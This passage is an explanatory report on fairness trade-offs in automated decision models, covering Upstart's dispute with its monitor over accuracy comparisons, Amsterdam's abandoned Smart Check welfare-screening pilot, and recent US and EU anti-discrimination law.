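The monitor estimated the range within which the existing model was likely to perform, and presumed that any alternative within that range was good enough. Upstart compared the two models' accuracy directly and estimated the uncertainty in the difference. An invented example shows how they could reach opposite conclusions. On 10,000 past loans, the existing model is right about 8,000 and the alternative about 7,950. They disagree about 300 loans, of which the existing model gets 175 right and the alternative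 125. (Upstart's real measure concerns predicted cash flow, but the reasoning is the same.)

| | Monitor's comparison | Upstart's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The existing model's accuracy | The difference between the models |
| Estimate | 80% | 0.5 points |
| 95% range | 79.2% to 80.8% | 0.2 to 0.8 points |
| Conclusion | The alternative, at 79.5%, is within the range | The alternative is less accurate |

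Upstart's range is narrower because Upstart compares both models on the same loans, so an unusually difficult sample affects both. That is the better way to tell whether one model is more accurate. But as the monitor pointed out, a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business.

The monitor's range is also an imperfect measure of business importance. With a million loans instead of 10,000, it would shrink to less than a tenth of a point on either side, and the same alternative would fail even though it was no worse for the business. A limit based on lost revenue, or on what the lender already tolerates, would avoid this problem. Relman Colfax describes lenders that accept, say, a 5% drop in performance when a model is used on new data, and might therefore accept the same drop from a fairer model.

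Upstart replied that it differs from an ordinary bank because its business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor found mixed evidence on the business effects. An alternative model would probably have benefited Upstart directly, but could have affected its lending partners and investors. The alternative was practically indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone.

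Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including that it look for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's. Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, which US law allows for disadvantaged borrowers, but the other parties did not endorse it. The parties did not resolve the main dispute. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model. Upstart decided how much accuracy to give up. The advocacy groups could publicise the disagreement but could not settle it, and borrowers had no direct role.

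### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people affected by Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged those scoring above .56 for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them.

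The city's fairness criterion was "false positive share", the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials chose it to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because they thought it was too concerned with efficiency. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, calculated how the original model performed on several criteria:

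| Criterion | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is 4 percentage points by the city's criterion and 18 by the false positive rate, while the false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants. Even if the model had met the city's criterion perfectly, the false positive rates would still have differed. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing that warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing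 to investigate and 26% of the Dutch ones.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among people who had not. This nearly equalised the false positive shares, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

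The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, wanted the city to abandon the experiment. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, quotes the council's letter of March 2022. The council argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also considered the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control.

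The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. It accepted advice on how to build the model but not on whether to use one, and no adjustment to the balance could have met the council's main objection. Elected city councillors had even less influence at this stage because they heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. It was meant to test whether the model detected problem applications better than caseworkers, with fewer false positives and less bias. Before the pilot, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of the system, stated that the model was more effective than staff and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

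Accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. It also found that the model was now biased in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The city says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse gives more detail, though it relied on totals supplied by the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier data. Any claim about whether the model or the caseworkers did better is less certain because, as Lighthouse points out, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the pilot had no caseworker decisions to compare it with.

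The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended ending it, while the project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024.

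Certainty was a very hard condition to meet. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with the Dutch university news site Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. The caseworkers did not meet the condition either. The city's earlier tests had found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, yet the city went back to relying on them. Ending the pilot did not make the process fair, though it was still a reasonable response to a model with no clear benefit.

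### What US law allows

US law restricts how a lender reaches its chosen balance more than which balance it chooses. As Relman Colfax explains, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act forbid disparate treatment, which includes using race, sex or a close substitute as a variable in a credit model, with limited exceptions. Separate thresholds for Black and white applicants would be disparate treatment. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bans different cutoff scores by race or sex on job-related tests.

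The government has narrowed one of the exceptions, special purpose credit programs. In June 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, withdrew its guidance on offering them (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). Rouzer (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the bureau's new lending rule also bans certain types, including programs that lenders have used to address racial disparities.

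The law on disparate impact has changed even more. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an executive order of 23 April 2025 told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB's rule, published a year later and in effect since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact claims. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). KPMG notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains.

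Courts may overturn the rule. Two civil rights and community development organisations sued to overturn it in October 2026, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. The executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, with limits.

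Some states have moved in the other direction. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, housing and employment. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders are challenging it in federal court. They say the rule makes them prove there was no less discriminatory alternative, and that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the challenge when the article appeared. In Massachusetts, a student lender settled allegations that it had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact, according to the National Law Review.

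If the bank in the example makes consumer loans and its two groups are racial, it can't use separate thresholds. On the CFPB's interpretation, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't require the bank to search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, so it can keep the profit-maximising threshold of .55 for everyone. It could still search for a fairer model that doesn't use race. It is less clear whether the bank could safely choose a model because of its racial results, since opponents might call that choice race-conscious too. A mortgage lender has less freedom because the Fair Housing Act, and in some states local law, still applies.

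Disparate impact testing also limits the choice of fairness criterion. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, criticise the traditional focus on differences in approval rates and interest rates. They want the law to also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group.

### What EU law allows

EU equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies this distinction to services such as loans as well as to work, and a 2004 directive covers sex discrimination in access to goods and services. EU rules on age, religion,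 disability and sexual orientation mainly concern employment, though national laws often go further.

These directives don't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap. Whether a bank kept its equal opportunity gap within 5 points would therefore not by itself determine whether it had complied with the law. If challenged, the bank would have to justify the disadvantage, including by showing that a less harmful method would not work. Setting separate thresholds by race or sex could be direct discrimination. The directives let member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, but they do not give banks a general right to design their own.

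The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess loan applications or screen CVs (Euronews, 2025). An amending regulation delayed these duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Equality law applies in the meantime.

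The amendments have already removed one obstacle to checking for bias. Developers often need data on characteristics such as ethnicity to measure a gap between groups, but privacy law restricts their use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new regulation widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. However, the AI Act doesn't specify which gap to measure or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Developers and deployers will still make those choices, and may have to defend them under equality law.
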